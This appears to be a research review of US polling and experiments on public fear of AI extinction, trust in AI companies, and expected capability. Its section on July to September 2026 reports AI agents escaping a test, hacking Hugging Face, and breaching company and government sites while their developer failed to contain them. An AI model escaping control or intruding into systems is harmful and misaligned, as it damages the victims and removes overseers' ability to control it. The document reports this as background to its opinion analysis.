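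In CBS News's September poll, people who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of AI. Fear for jobs may spread into a general sense of danger, which would be a rival explanation for why people expect catastrophe, or some people may take a dark view of everything about AI, including its effect on jobs.

In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70 and 69 percent), so the frequent users were not more fearful of every threat. Perhaps they were more concerned about AI because they had seen what it could do. Similarly, in a later YouGov survey summarized in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, 49 percent of people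 who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36 percent overall.

But age could account for much of both results. In 2023, 60 percent of adults under 30 feared that AI would end humanity, twice the share among people 65 and older, while concern about nuclear weapons did not vary with age. In the August 2025 survey, 34 percent of adults under 30 said they understood a great deal about what AI is, compared with 5 percent of people 65 and older. To separate the effect of familiarity from that of age, YouGov would have to compare heavy users and non-users of the same age.

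The 2023 poll is better evidence against general pessimism as the main explanation. YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction, much as Rethink Priorities later proposed. AI ranked fifth for concern, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. About 46 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI, but only about 10 percent were concerned about all nine causes. So nearly four in five of those concerned about AI were not concerned about every cause. Some of them may still be generally pessimistic, since a person could worry about the other eight causes but not about alien invasion.

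### Concern about extinction since 2023

Our World in Data notes that most surveys about AI capture opinion at only one moment. The most useful exception is YouGov's repeated question about AI and the end of the human race. YouGov has also asked more than once whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative.

| Date | Sample | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Expect negative effects on society |
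|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% | |
| April 7 to 11, 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% | |
| Late November to early December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | | 37% | 40% |
| June 27 to 30, 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% | 47% |
| March 31 to April 2, 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% | 46% |

YouGov's publications confirm every extinction figure except the 36 percent, which comes from MarketingProfs. That figure is plausible because YouGov (2025) gives 37 percent for the following March. The question's wording hardly changed between the first poll of 2023 and the poll of 2026. Both asked how concerned people were "about the possibility" that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth.

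The population changed slightly, from all US adults to adult citizens, and the preceding questions changed too. In the earliest poll, people had just read about an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a pause and mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity." Critics complained that reading about the letter might have frightened respondents. For the second poll, YouGov moved the question about a pause after the one about extinction, added other threats, and did not ask people how concerned they were if they had already said that extinction from AI was impossible. The result was again 46 percent.

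This makes it less likely, though still possible, that the order of the questions caused the later changes. In 2026 the extinction question was the last of 30 published questions, after others about deepfakes, weapons and the use of deadly force. Thinking about those topics first may have made people readier to express concern.

The fall from 46 percent to 36 percent is about twice what sampling error would normally explain. The rise from 37 percent to 43 percent between March and June 2025 only just exceeds sampling error, if the March poll was about as large as the June one. The difference between 43 and 45 percent could easily be chance. Concern about extinction therefore fell substantially after the spring of 2023, recovered during 2025, and was about where it had started by the spring of 2026.

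Between late 2024 and April 2026, the share of Americans expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose by 12 points, and the share concerned about extinction rose again, by nine. Americans may have become more negative about AI generally, with fear of extinction as one part of that change. The two attitudes are still distinct. In 2023, people who used AI often were more concerned about extinction than others, but in June 2025, weekly users were nearly twice as likely to expect a positive effect on society as a negative one.

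Fear for jobs does not track these changes well. The share of workers who thought AI would reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48 percent in August 2024 to 31 percent in June 2025, although concern about extinction was rising by the end of that period. The share worried about their own industry had risen again to 41 percent by April 2026. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share expecting AI to reduce jobs in the country as a whole rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. People may find it easier to imagine AI replacing workers in general than replacing themselves.

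Some similar-looking results do not belong in the series because they come from different questions. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41 percent feared that "a technology" would end the human race, which could mean nuclear weapons rather than AI. In the August 2025 survey, only 16 percent named AI or robots among the three likeliest causes of extinction. Comparing that figure with the 43 percent from June does not show that fear fell sharply over the summer.

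### Did worry follow capability?

AI capability grew throughout this period, so it cannot by itself explain why concern first fell. METR estimated that the time horizon of the best AI systems has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, it grew about 24-fold between April 2023 and the end of November 2024, while concern about extinction fell by ten points. The time horizon then grew about another 13-fold by April 2026, and concern rose by nine points.

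Few Americans follow METR's charts, and they may notice progress only when it reaches their phones or the evening news. The longest polling series fits this idea. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. It was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022, then jumped to 52 percent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT introduced many people to AI. Over the next three years it stayed between 50 and 52 percent.

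The latest figure comes from a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 3,488 adults, conducted from June 22 to 28, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Samples of that size would almost certainly have detected a steady rise in concern after 2023. But Pew asks about daily life, and a person can be comfortable with an AI assistant at work while fearing what later AI systems will do. The series is therefore good evidence that the public reacted to AI's arrival, but weak evidence about how people imagine an AI catastrophe.

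YouGov's April 2026 survey tested more directly whether people expect AI to become more capable. YouGov asked each respondent how AI compares with professionals today, and how it will compare in ten years, at 15 tasks drawn randomly from a list of 22. On average across the tasks, 19 percent said AI was already better than professionals, and 23 percent said it would be in ten years. Between the two questions, the share rose from 34 to 37 percent for creating software and from 26 to 28 percent for scientific research, but fell from 47 to 45 percent for translating languages.

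The typical respondent apparently expected ten years of progress to change very little, which is nearly the opposite of capability extrapolation. Yet 45 percent of the same sample were concerned that AI would end the human race. Other answers fit extrapolation better, since 54 percent thought AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so. People may find it easier to accept a general idea of superhuman AI than to picture a machine running a business better than a person.

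The averages could also hide a minority who expect dramatic progress and account for most of the fear. Only 18 percent of the sample were very concerned about extinction, and all of them could belong to that minority. YouGov could test this by checking whether people who are very concerned expect more progress in AI's abilities than people who are not concerned at all.

### Did worry follow distrust?

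Distrust of AI companies was already very high in 2023. That year, a YouGov survey of 1,001 Americans commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, found that 82 percent of voters did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University found that Americans thought businesses were doing too little about AI. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), 78 percent said AI companies wanted AI to give the companies more power, but 71 percent thought they were trying to bring about scientific and medical advances.

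The 82 percent distrust in 2023 and Quinnipiac's 74 percent in 2026 do not show a trend, because one question concerned self-regulation and the other concerned the leaders personally. A person could trust a chief executive and still want an outside inspector. The results do suggest that distrust has been a majority view for at least three years. If it has hardly changed, it could help keep fear high, but it could not explain why concern about extinction fell by ten points and then came back.

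For the best repeated measure of trust, Bentley University and Gallup ask whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The question covers banks and supermarkets as well as AI laboratories, so it only loosely measures trust in AI developers. In 2026, 27 percent said they trusted businesses to do this, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Gallup (2026) says attitudes toward AI had improved for two years before cooling in 2026, and that young adults became especially skeptical of how businesses use it. The share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year.

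YouGov's and Gallup's polls are both consistent with some easing of worry after 2023, but they differ on 2025, which makes it hard to explain YouGov's series with Gallup's. In YouGov's polls, the share expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 40 to 47 percent between March and June 2025, whereas Gallup still found improvement that year. Pew found almost no change. One of the polling organizations may have had an unusual sample, or people may have grown more worried about the future while feeling better about the AI they already used.

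Young voters' answers also fit poorly with the distrust explanation. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63 percent of 1,001 registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, seven points more than two years earlier. Among voters under 30, the share rose 13 points. Yet younger voters favored letting the technology industry monitor its own products, while voters 65 and older preferred Congress. If distrust of the industry had driven the increase, one would expect younger voters to prefer Congress. However, they may dislike Congress even more than they dislike the industry.

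Many people also distrust AI companies without fearing extinction. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 74 percent of Americans were concerned that AI would concentrate power in technology companies, and 45 percent were concerned that it would end the human race, so at least 29 percent had the first concern without the second. Like the critics who think AI is weak, these people are evidence that distrust alone is not enough to make someone expect catastrophe.

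Anger may be a better sign of changing views about the industry than worry, because people are usually angry at someone. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who feel angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. YouGov's measure of concern about extinction rose during much of the same period. But people could be angry at employers who replace staff, at schools or at the government. And the fact that both measures rose over two years is only weak evidence that one caused the other to rise.

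### The events of July to September 2026

OpenAI acknowledged in July that Hugging Face, which runs an open-source AI community, was the company its escaped agents had hacked. Pointer (2026) recounts in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that agents from major technology firms also breached the websites of private companies, research institutions and government agencies over several months. In September, several current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued publicly for a slowdown, and his counterparts Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed that the industry should pace itself.

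OpenAI later canceled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns and postponed its plans to sell shares to the public. Trump rejected calls for more regulation because he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China. Major AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that provides for internal and external reviews.

A rise in public fear after these events would fit almost every explanation. The Hugging Face attack was news about capability, since it showed that AI agents could escape a test and break into another organization. OpenAI's failure to contain them was also news about the company's conduct, or about how hard such systems are to control. People who heard about the attack from a prominent, frightened expert received a warning along with the facts.

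The executives' statements are just as hard to classify. They were warnings, but Amodei and Altman also see unreleased models, so the public could learn something about capability from their alarm. A distrustful listener could take a call for a slower pace as an admission that the companies had been reckless, while a more trusting one could take it as a sign of responsible behavior. OpenAI's canceled release might likewise reassure people that the company was willing to stop, or frighten them because it had built something it was afraid to sell.

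The polls were also badly timed for separating the effect of the hacking from the effect of the warnings. Pew, YouGov and The Argument finished their polls before the Hugging Face attack became public. Politico began interviewing during the September warnings, and the other polls on extinction followed. To separate the two effects, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question in June, in August and again in late September. YouGov's 45 percent in April and Quinnipiac's 73 percent in September don't show how much fear rose, because the questions were worded differently (see the table of wordings).

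Quinnipiac did repeat one question across the summer. In September, 53 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed since March. The incidents and warnings evidently did not convince many more people that AI would harm them day to day. They could still have raised fear of extinction, because people judge that risk separately. In the ABC poll, half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, although 57 percent called it bad for society and a third saw a high risk of extinction.

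YouGov could still measure the combined effect by repeating its extinction question unchanged. A figure well above 45 percent would show that fear had grown since April, but the hacking, the companies' conduct and the executives' warnings would all remain possible reasons.

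## Survey studies that link trust to perceived risk

Quinnipiac's announcement did not show whether people who distrust AI executives worry more about human survival than people who trust them. Survey researchers can test this by asking the same people about both attitudes and calculating the correlation between their answers. They did this for nuclear power, gene technology and other hazards long before ChatGPT, but disagreed about what the results meant.

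### Trust and risk before AI

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic argued that distrust of the people who analyze and manage risks plays a central role in public conflicts over hazards, and he rejected the view that these conflicts come from public ignorance or irrationality. Someone who lives near a nuclear plant cannot inspect the reactor, so her idea of the danger depends partly on whether she believes the operator and the regulator.

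Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, reasoned that people would depend most on trust in the authorities when they know little about a hazard, because people who know more can judge the danger themselves. As they expected, trust was related to perceived risk mainly for hazards that people knew little about. But the study had only 91 participants, all students, who may differ from adults in general. Later versions of the theory give more weight to whether people think the authorities mean well than to whether people think they are competent.

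Other researchers doubted that trust mattered so much. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that it had only weak effects on perceived risk. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon argued that influence also runs the other way, with people's attitudes to a technology shaping their trust in those who manage it. In their view, a shopper who already dislikes genetically modified food may come to distrust the officials who approve it. In the review *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2021) acknowledged that the importance of trust has often been questioned, and argued that the form of trust people rely on also matters.

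### The 2023 survey of American adults

The most relevant study of AI is *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). It used a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023, with a sample that matched the census on age, gender, race, education, income and region. The score for perceived risk is the average of four answers, and the score for trust in the AI industry is the average of three.

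| Score | Question | Average answer (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | AI is likely to cause human extinction | 3.86 |
| Perceived risk | Robots and AIs may harm the respondent personally | 4.39 |
| Perceived risk | Robots and AIs may harm people in the USA | 4.94 |
| Perceived risk | Robots and AIs may harm future generations | 5.07 |
| Industry trust | How far the respondent trusts the companies involved in AI systems | 3.42 |
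| Industry trust | Whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits | 3.19 |
| Industry trust | Whether the creators of an AI can control all current and future versions of it | About 3.4 |

People answered the last two questions with "yes," "no" or "not sure," which the researchers scored as 7, 1 and 4. Judging by the average and spread of the answers to the question about safety and profits, about 49 percent said no, 22 percent said yes and 29 percent were unsure. The preprint gives an average of 4.84 for the question about control, but this is probably a mistake, because it repeats the figure for a different question and doesn't fit the overall trust score of 3.34. The table instead shows the value that would fit that score.

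Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted more perceived less risk. The correlation with perceived risk was −0.43 for trust in AI technologies, −0.39 for trust in the industry and −0.31 for trust in governments. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error on the industry figure would be about 0.05 in either direction.

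Trust in the industry and perceived risk have a correlation of −0.39, so they share about 15 percent of their variance. On the survey's scales, a person whose trust was 1.83 points higher would typically have a risk score about 0.63 points lower.

A correlation of this size still makes a visible difference between groups. If both scores followed bell curves, about 63 percent of the less trusting half of the population would also be in the more worried half, compared with 37 percent of the more trusting half. If concern and distrust were linked this strongly in Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, about 79 percent of people with little or no trust in AI leaders would be concerned about survival, compared with about 56 percent of everyone else. This is only a rough guess, because the poll asked different questions three years later.

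### What the two scores measure

Only one of the four risk questions concerns extinction. Someone who strongly agrees with the three general statements about harm but strongly disagrees that AI is likely to cause extinction would score 5.5, well above the average of 4.56. The average correlation between the four answers was about 0.65 (calculated from the reliability that Bullock and colleagues report), but distrust could still be closely related to fear of ordinary harm and only weakly related to fear of extinction. The data are open, so anyone could check this by correlating industry trust with the extinction question alone.

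A more serious weakness of the trust score is that its third question also measures how hard respondents think AI is to control. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, would presumably say that developers cannot control all future versions of an AI. That answer would lower his trust score even though he thinks well of his employer. Views about control could therefore produce part of the correlation even if opinions of the companies had no effect on fear.

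The survey team treated beliefs about control in two different ways. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), an earlier report on the same survey, used a similar statement, that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems, and counted disagreement with it toward a person's risk score. Both choices are defensible, but a researcher who wants to compare distrust with the belief that AI will be hard to control has to score beliefs about control separately.

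The choice of questions also changed the result for government. The correlation of −0.31 comes from one question about how much people trust governments. When Bullock and colleagues combined it with two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, the correlation with perceived risk weakened to −0.12. Many people may believe that governments could control AI companies but doubt that they will.

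Measurement error can make the correlation look weaker or stronger than it is. Careless answers and vague questions usually weaken a correlation, and correcting for the reported reliability of the two scores would strengthen this one from −0.39 to about −0.48. But people answered everything in one sitting, so some may have given darker answers throughout because they were in a gloomy mood, which would have inflated the correlation. Bullock and colleagues tested for a single factor behind all the main answers and found that it accounted for 37 percent of the variance, below the usual warning level of 50 percent. They caution that the test is not definitive.

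The published analysis leaves out expected capability, although the survey asked respondents when artificial general intelligence, human-level AI and superintelligence would arrive. Pauketat and colleagues report that most expected very advanced AI within a few years. Researchers could use the existing data to test whether people who expected superintelligence sooner also perceived more risk.

Such a test of capability extrapolation would need to include people who expect superintelligence never to arrive. They are an essential comparison group because they should be among the least worried. The team reasonably left them out when it calculated the typical arrival date. The survey also didn't define terms like "superintelligence", so two people who gave the same date may have imagined very different machines.

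According to *Public Opinion on AI Safety: AIMS 2023 and 2021 Summary*, perceived threat from AI rose between 2021 and 2023, and people came to expect sentient AI sooner. These population-wide changes are some evidence that people fear AI because they expect it to become more capable. But the people who came to expect sentient AI sooner may not be the ones who became more afraid, and sentience is not the same as the ability to cause a catastrophe.

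### Adding expected capability to the comparison

If people who distrust developers also expect AI to become more powerful, distrust could be related to fear only because both go with high expectations of AI. Researchers can check this with a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly trust and risk go together among people with the same expectation of capability. With T for trust, R for perceived risk and C for expected capability, the formula is

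partial r(T,R) = [r(T,R) − r(C,R) × r(C,T)] / √[(1 − r(C,R)²) × (1 − r(C,T)²)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that expected capability has a correlation of 0.30 with perceived risk and −0.20 with trust. Controlling for expected capability would then change the correlation between trust and perceived risk from −0.39 to (−0.39 + 0.06) / 0.93, or about −0.35. Expected capability would explain only a small part of the link between trust and risk.

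The first row of this table shows that example, and the other rows show what would happen with different invented numbers.

| Capability and risk | Capability and trust | Trust and risk, with capability held constant | Capability and risk, with trust held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.48 | 0.42 |
| 0.65 | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

Expected capability could explain the whole link between trust and perceived risk only if it were very strongly related to both, as in the last row. The second row may be more realistic than the first, because people who think AI is capable may trust its makers more. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked more than 12,000 Americans to complete a comparison beginning "AI is like." People whose metaphors presented AI as competent tended to trust AI more. Their answers were about the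 technology and its present abilities, not its developers or its future abilities. But if people who expect more capable AI also trust developers more, ignoring expected capability makes the link between distrust and fear look weaker than it is.

A partial correlation also assumes that the link has the same strength at every level of expected capability. In the formula for loss of control, distrust raises the risk estimate much more for people who expect powerful AI. Suppose the correlation between trust and risk is −0.70 among the half of the population that expects powerful AI and −0.08 among the other half. If the two halves have the same averages and spreads, the correlation for everybody is −0.39. A researcher would have to calculate the correlation separately for each half to find the difference.

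The same formula can be applied to attitudes that Bullock and colleagues did measure. Trust in AI technologies (chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI) correlated at 0.67 with trust in the industry. Holding trust in the technologies constant reduces the correlation between industry trust and perceived risk from −0.39 to about −0.15, or roughly 2 percent of shared variance. Most of the apparent link between perceived risk and distrust of the industry therefore overlaps with a wider distrust of AI.

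Distrust of companies may still matter. Someone may distrust chatbots because she distrusts the firms that make them, and holding her trust in chatbots constant would then remove part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure.

The overlap is even greater for trust in governments, which had a correlation of 0.68 with trust in the industry. With industry trust held constant, the correlation between trust in governments and perceived risk shrinks from −0.31 to about −0.07. So people who trust governments perceive less risk mostly because they tend to trust AI companies too. Some people distrust the companies but count on regulators to protect them, though they don't seem to be typical.

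### Autonomy, capability and knowledge

Several other studies measured beliefs about AI's abilities, but each used a different proxy for expected capability. For the first of four studies in *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 people online. They asked whether AI can operate without human help, how its problem-solving compares with people's, and whether its interests align with human interests. They measured perceived threat to society with statements such as "because of AI, I worry that something bad is going to happen to society."

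In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,100 people in Germany. Each respondent rated 15 developments, drawn at random from a list of 71, on how likely they were within ten years and how much personal risk they would pose.

The largest of these surveys used face-to-face interviews across China. In *Beyond Risk Reduction*, Ding, Wu and Wang (2026) analyzed 6,617 adults' answers to questions about trust in automated systems and about risks such as job losses, privacy violations and biased algorithms. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) asked 400 online workers about their politics and how risky they thought it was to rely on AI.

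| Study | Belief or trait | Link with perceived risk or threat |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | AI can act without human help | 0.28 |
| Zhao and colleagues | AI is intelligent | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Zhao and colleagues | AI's interests align with people's | −0.28 |
| Brauner and colleagues | The AI developments will happen within ten years | 0.21 |
| Ding and colleagues | Automated systems are benevolent | −0.20 |
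| Ding and colleagues | Automated systems are competent | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Ding and colleagues | The respondent understands AI | 0.17 |
| Castelo and Ward | The respondent is socially conservative | 0.08 (not significant) |

The first four figures are simple correlations. The others are regression coefficients, which hold some other attitudes or traits constant, so small differences between the two kinds mean little.

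Beliefs about AI's intentions and autonomy predicted fear better than beliefs about its intelligence. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, perceived autonomy and perceived alignment of interests were almost unrelated, and each explained about 8 percent of the variance in perceived threat. Perceived intelligence added almost nothing. In China, too, people who thought automated systems were benevolent perceived less risk, while belief in the systems' competence made no clear difference. This fits the later versions of Siegrist and Cvetkovich's theory, in which good intentions matter more than competence.

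These results are weaker evidence against capability extrapolation than they appear. Both studies asked about AI or automated systems in general, not about what AI will be able to do in ten years. A person can consider today's AI less intelligent than people and still fear what it will become. Autonomy is also hard to classify. The ability to work without help is a capability, but it makes a system harder to supervise, so it could also lead people to think the system is harder to control.

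The German study comes closer because its questions were about the future. People who thought the listed developments were more likely also perceived more risk, although the two scores shared only about 4 percent of their variance. But the list mixed abilities with good and bad outcomes, from AI creating many jobs to AI considering humans a threat, so someone could get a high likelihood score by expecting harm rather than capability. A better measure would cover only abilities, such as carrying out a year-long research project or running a company, and leave the consequences to separate questions.

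Zhao and colleagues found a much stronger link, a correlation of 0.63, between seeing AI as a threat to society and holding conspiracy beliefs about it. Half of the conspiracy questions were about powerful people, for example that governments and corporations use AI to monitor everyone. Agreeing with these resembles distrust of developers' motives, but constant surveillance is also a threat to society, so the two scores partly measure the same thing. The other half of the questions blamed AI itself, and people who agreed with one half usually agreed with the other. The correlation therefore does not clearly show that suspicion of people matters more than beliefs about technology.

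The evidence is mixed on whether people who know more about AI see it as riskier. Chinese respondents who understood AI better perceived slightly more risk, but in the American data, people with more exposure to AI and news about it perceived slightly less (a correlation of −0.11). In YouGov's 2023 poll, frequent users of AI were more concerned about extinction than people who never used it. Understanding AI, using it and reading about it may affect fear differently.

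None of these results tests Siegrist and Cvetkovich's theory that trust matters more to people who know less. A test would compare how strongly trust correlates with perceived risk among well-informed and poorly informed people. The Chinese data may be poorly suited to this because Ding and colleagues excluded respondents who answered "do not know" to important questions. This removed about 36 percent of the valid sample, presumably including many of the people who knew least about AI.

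In the same study, people who were generally more ready to trust automated systems perceived slightly more risk, with a coefficient of 0.07. Ding and colleagues suggest that such people engage more with information about AI and so notice its dangers as well as its benefits.

Political ideology seems to be a weak explanation of why some people see AI as riskier than others do. Castelo and Ward expected conservatives to perceive more risk because earlier research had found them more sensitive to threats. Conservatives did see more risk in AI for medical diagnosis (0.14) and driverless cars (0.22), but the difference for AI in general was too small to distinguish from chance. The result would probably be clearer if a general sensitivity to threat were the main reason people fear AI. Gender mattered more. Women rated the risk of relying on AI in general about seven points higher than men did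 on a 100-point scale. The study predates ChatGPT, and the parties' positions on AI have changed since.

None of these studies measured both trust in developers and expected capability, so they can't show which predicts fear better. Comparing −0.39 from the American study with 0.21 from the German one would not settle the question, because the trust score came from direct questions about trust, while the likelihood score was only a rough substitute for expected capability. The 2023 American survey is still the best source on this question because the same respondents answered questions about both.

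### Whether fear comes before distrust

The correlation between trust and perceived risk would be the same if people feared AI first and distrusted its developers as a result. Some researchers model the relationship in this direction. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) used fear of AI to predict trust in AI in *Beyond the machine*, based on a November 2024 survey of 1,040 people in the United Kingdom and 2,195 in Japan. On seven-point scales, each additional point of agreement that AI is scary went with 0.23 points less trust in the United Kingdom and 0.11 points less in Japan. These estimates control for respondents' trust in government, scientists and other people, and their confidence that they know how AI can help them. Pickering and colleagues state that they cannot claim causation. Castelo and Ward also treated perceived risk as the reason some people feel uncomfortable relying on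 AI.

The British and Japanese results also complicate the idea that fear for jobs spreads into general distrust. In Japan, people who expected AI to replace their own job trusted AI slightly more than others did, and in the United Kingdom there was no clear relationship. Pickering and colleagues suggest that Japan's aging population and labor shortages make automation seem necessary there. Another possibility is that people expect AI to take over their whole job only if they consider it reliable. If so, this is further evidence that people who believe AI is capable can also trust it.

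Bullock and colleagues first used trust, along with age, gender and other characteristics, to predict support for banning advanced AI. People who trusted the industry more were slightly less supportive of bans, with a coefficient of −0.11. After the researchers added perceived risk to the model, the coefficient for trust was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. They concluded that trust in companies may affect support for bans mainly through its effect on perceived risk. This interpretation depends on trust influencing perceived risk, rather than the reverse.

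The same pattern would appear if fear of AI came first and made people both distrust the companies and support bans. Distrustful people would then support bans more often, but the difference would disappear among people who were equally afraid. The result therefore shows that trust in companies has little connection with support for bans apart from perceived risk, but not that trust determines perceived risk.

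Trust and fear could also both depend on how much a person likes AI. In the German survey, people who saw AI as more useful tended to see it as less risky, with a correlation of −0.64. People who judged usefulness and danger separately would probably not produce such a strong correlation, because many powerful technologies are both useful and dangerous. Many respondents may have started with a good or bad feeling about AI and answered both questions accordingly. If so, Poortinga and Pidgeon's argument about gene technology would apply to AI too.

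That general feeling changed in the years after ChatGPT's release. Cheng and colleagues found that Americans' metaphors for AI became 41 percent warmer between May 2023 and August 2024. Concern about extinction fell in YouGov's polls over roughly the same period. Growing familiarity with a friendly chatbot might explain both changes, but the evidence is only suggestive because the two studies questioned different people.

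Interviewing the same people several times would help separate these explanations. If distrust causes fear, people who distrust AI companies in the spring should become more afraid by the fall than trusting people who were equally afraid at the start. If fear causes distrust, people who are afraid in the spring should lose more trust than calmer people who were equally trusting at the start. Both could happen at once. Researchers would also need to ask people each time how capable they expect AI to become, because an impressive new model released between interviews could both frighten people and make them trust the company that released it less.

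## Experiments that change what people are told

Surveys leave open whether distrust makes people afraid of AI or fear makes them distrust its developers. If experimenters choose at random who reads a report of company misconduct, the readers and non-readers should be about equally afraid beforehand. If the readers are more afraid afterward, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance, the report must have caused it, since their fear could not have affected who received the report.

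### Warnings about extinction

The largest experiments tested news headlines. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw five headlines with short opening texts about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not vary between topics.

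Participants then rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes. Headlines about existential risk raised the rating for existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment (3,000 Americans in February 2024) and by 0.25 points in the third (4,800 Americans in June 2024). If the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their average, was about 1.2 points, as would be typical for such a scale, the effect was about 0.2 standard deviations. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rating rose by 0.31 points, but this rise was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses.

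The question only partly measures whether people expect catastrophe, because someone could think AI capable of ending humanity and still not expect it to happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed that their question mixed different judgments, and later also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years. But for existential risks, the main article gives regression results only for the original question. The article reports no follow-up interviews, so it is unclear how long the effect lasted.

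These headlines were warnings, so they are a poor test of whether people come to fear catastrophe on their own after learning what AI can do. The group that read about AI's benefits is a better test. If people infer catastrophic risk from AI's capabilities, this group should have rated existential risks higher than the control group did, even though all its headlines were positive. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so anyone could check this.

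In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, which advocates reducing threats to humanity's survival, recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, an online platform for finding survey participants. Each person read an article or watched a video about the danger of AI. The average probability they gave for AI causing human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

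In April 2023, another 350 Americans did the same for Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, with 50 people for each of seven media items.

| Media item | Average change in probability of extinction (percentage points) | Average change in concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | +11 | +1.3 |
| CNBC | +9 | +1.3 |
| CNN | +9 | +1.5 |
| The Economist | about +8 | +1.5 |
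| Fox News video | about +8 | +0.7 |
| Fox News article | about +4 | +0.9 |
| Time, by Barten and Yampolskiy | about +4 | +1.3 |

The tests measured the right outcome, but their design is weak. Neither had a control group, and people who answer the same question twice, with an article about extinction in between, may guess what the researchers hope to find. The ranking of the items is also unreliable. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, each average would have a margin of error of about four points. The Observatory did not measure how long the changes lasted, although it cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

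Kestin and Soares's survey at Harvard has the same weakness. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match from before and after the event, the average probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. It rose by 12 points among the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the arguments. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher answer afterward, and two gave a lower one. A loss of faith in regulators should not explain the rise, because the question ruled out outside intervention. The audience may have come to think that powerful AI was more likely or harder to control, or that the companies were less careful.

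In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes a randomized experiment with 1,200 Americans, done for an Oxford master's dissertation. Three groups each read a different article, and a control group read none. All three articles said that AI was advancing rapidly and could become powerful enough to cause catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

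On a seven-point scale of existential risk, the fearful article raised ratings the most and the hopeful article raised them the least. Two percent of the control group chose the highest rating, compared with 9 percent of those who read the fearful article. All three articles described rapid progress, so progress alone cannot explain why their readers differed. Perhaps the hopeful article persuaded some readers that control was easier, or that somebody competent was working on it. But it also had a different tone, and Johanna's analysis suggests that fearful emotions were the main reason for the higher ratings. Johanna advises caution because the dissertation tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. Participants also answered the questions right after reading, so the results do not show a lasting change.

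### Forecasts and news of progress

In an experiment summarized in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of 2,440 US adults that "transformative AI" would cause job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave the rest no date. Earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, or more supportive of retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, the three groups given a date were more worried than the control group.

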